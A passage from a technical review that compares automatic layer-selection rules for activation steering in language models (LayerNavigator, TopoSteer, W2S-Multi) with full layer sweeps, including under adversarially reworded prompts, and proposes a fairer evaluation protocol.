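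The layer LayerNavigator selected moved by up to 17 layers according to the abstract, although the detailed results include average shifts of 20. The layer where steering works best did not necessarily move too. The largest shifts came from vectors that follow the main direction in which activations vary. With ordinary mean-difference vectors, the average shifts in the three models detailed in the main text were between 0.7 and 6.7 layers.

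Le and Le also found the best layers by testing them all. For mean-difference vectors, the distance between LayerNavigator's choice and the best layer changed like this, from the original wording to the altered one:

| Model | Following a religion | Conscientiousness | Self-improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1 → 0 | 1 → 1.3 | 1 → 3.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 1 → 8.7 | 1 → 15 | 2 → 17 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1 → 4 | 23 → 5 | 1 → 18.7 |

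In Qwen3-14B, the rule's choice moved too little to explain these distances. For the religion questions, it started one layer from the best layer and moved by 0.7 layers on average, yet it ended 8.7 layers away. The best layer must therefore have moved by at least seven layers on average. However, if steering hardly works on the altered questions, their best layer may be close to arbitrary.

Vectors built from the altered texts restored some of the steering effect on altered questions, mainly in the medium-sized and large models. LayerNavigator often failed to find the layer where these vectors worked best, so someone relying on it would have missed part of the improvement.

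These attacks are harsher than ordinary typos because the programs searched for wordings that made steering fail, and stopped once the steered model gave the desired answer a probability below 30%. People can also choose clean texts when they build a steering vector. With the original wording, LayerNavigator came within two layers of the best in eight of the nine cases in the table, which is good evidence that unsteered activations contain useful information. In the ninth case it missed by 23 layers, and a user can't detect that kind of failure without steering trials.

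### Settings that someone still has to choose

TopoSteer's developers present it as a method that needs no validation, but it comes in two variants, the original and the one that uses only the directions of the differences. Nguyen and colleagues tested both on six traits and also compared the original with their own version of W2S-Multi. The table gives the average probability of the answer that shows the trait, in percent, over steering one, two and three layers:

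| Model | Random middle layers | LayerNavigator | TopoSteer | TopoSteer, directions only | W2S-Multi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 73.10 | 76.76 | 78.22 | 77.19 | 78.06 |
| Llama 8B | 83.22 | 84.19 | 84.54 | 84.84 | 85.83 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 62.46 | 64.89 | 62.28 | 76.37 | 68.58 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.54 | 85.56 | 85.86 | 85.58 | 89.03 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 83.00 | 82.75 | 83.60 | 83.52 | 84.75 |
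| Average | 77.47 | 78.83 | 78.90 | 81.50 | 81.25 |

The original variant is better in three models and the directions-only variant in two. Most of the gaps are small, but in Qwen2.5-3B the directions-only variant leads by 14 points, and the original does no better than random middle layers. The method provides no way to tell beforehand which variant suits a model. Always using the directions-only variant would give the best average here, but almost entirely because of Qwen2.5-3B, where it mostly picks the last layers.

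The number of layers to steer is also unsettled. With the directions-only variant, Llama 8B scored 82.70% with one steered layer, 87.09% with two and 84.73% with three, whereas Qwen2.5-3B kept improving up to three. The order of steering can also matter. When Nguyen and colleagues steered three layers of Qwen2.5-7B, adding them one at a time and recomputing the vectors after each, randomly chosen middle layers beat every rule.

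W2S-Multi replaces some of these decisions with trials. For each trait, Nguyen and colleagues steered every layer separately on 200 questions with known answers, which takes 6,600 runs in a 32-layer model. They then trained a small network to predict from a question's text which layers would help most. W2S-Multi took 15.9 minutes for all six traits, compared with 8.4 for the original TopoSteer. Its output was slightly less fluent (perplexity 14.53 versus 13.78).

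For yes-or-no questions, avoiding trials saved little more than a minute per trait and lowered the average score by 2.35 points. It would save more time for free-text behaviours, where each trial requires generating an answer and having a person or another model judge it. The comparison doesn't show how much of the 2.35-point difference came from the trials, because W2S-Multi also chooses layers separately for each question. A sweep that picked one fixed set of layers per trait would separate the two effects.

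A rule with settings can still count as fully automatic if one set of values works everywhere. The original W2S-Multi adds a step that tries a question's layers in order and stops when another layer no longer helps. *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models* fixed this step's six constants in advance, then checked 432 combinations and found none more than 0.23 points better. This result is encouraging, but it covers two models and six similar tasks, and the step itself uses steered runs. The study also trained a new predictor for every trait and model and didn't test whether a predictor works for traits or models it wasn't trained on.

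### A test that could settle the question

The existing comparisons are incomplete. Nguyen and colleagues included random layers but did not test every layer individually, while the study of $d'$ did so but set the candidate range by hand. A decisive test would start with a published rule that fixes every detail, including the variant, the candidate layers, the number of layers to steer and the strength. People other than its developers would apply it to models not used in its design, from several families and with different depths. The tasks would include free-text behaviours as well as multiple-choice questions, and some prompts would be reworded.

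Raj's study of steering and capability loss is a good model for the procedure, because Raj never chose another layer or strength after a failure on the new questions. The full sweep should do the same, so that its best layer isn't chosen because of a lucky score on the final test.

The result could be the share of the sweep's gain that the rule achieves at the same allowed loss of capability. With $\hat l$ for the rule's layer and $l^*$ for the layer that the sweep selected, it is

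$$R = \frac{E_\varepsilon(\hat l)}{E_\varepsilon(l^*)}$$

Suppose the layer chosen by the sweep gains 20 points on new questions, the layer chosen by the rule gains 17, and the middle layer gains 12. The rule then achieves 85% of the sweep's gain, and the middle layer achieves 60%. The middle layer is an important baseline because choosing it takes no computation. The average gain across all layers in the middle third would serve as the random baseline, and would be more reliable than the single random draw in earlier tests. Neither baseline needs extra runs, since the sweep already covers those layers.

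$E_\varepsilon$ uses the best strength for each layer, so it measures only how well the rule chooses a layer. A second score, using the strength that the rule prescribes, would show whether the whole procedure works unaided. The report should also state how often the rule's choice was worse than no steering, because the average can be good even when the rule makes some models worse.

The number of models tested matters more than the number of questions, because results for different behaviours in the same model are not independent. A worthless rule with an even chance of beating the midpoint in each model would beat it in every model about 3% of the time if five models were tested, and 12.5% of the time if only three were.

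A split point needs the same kind of test, but with training runs instead of steering runs. At the speed of the LayerTracer runs, training five models the size of Qwen3-0.6B at three boundaries each would take about ten weeks. Shorter runs would make the test practical, as long as a few full-length runs confirm that the boundaries rank in the same order.
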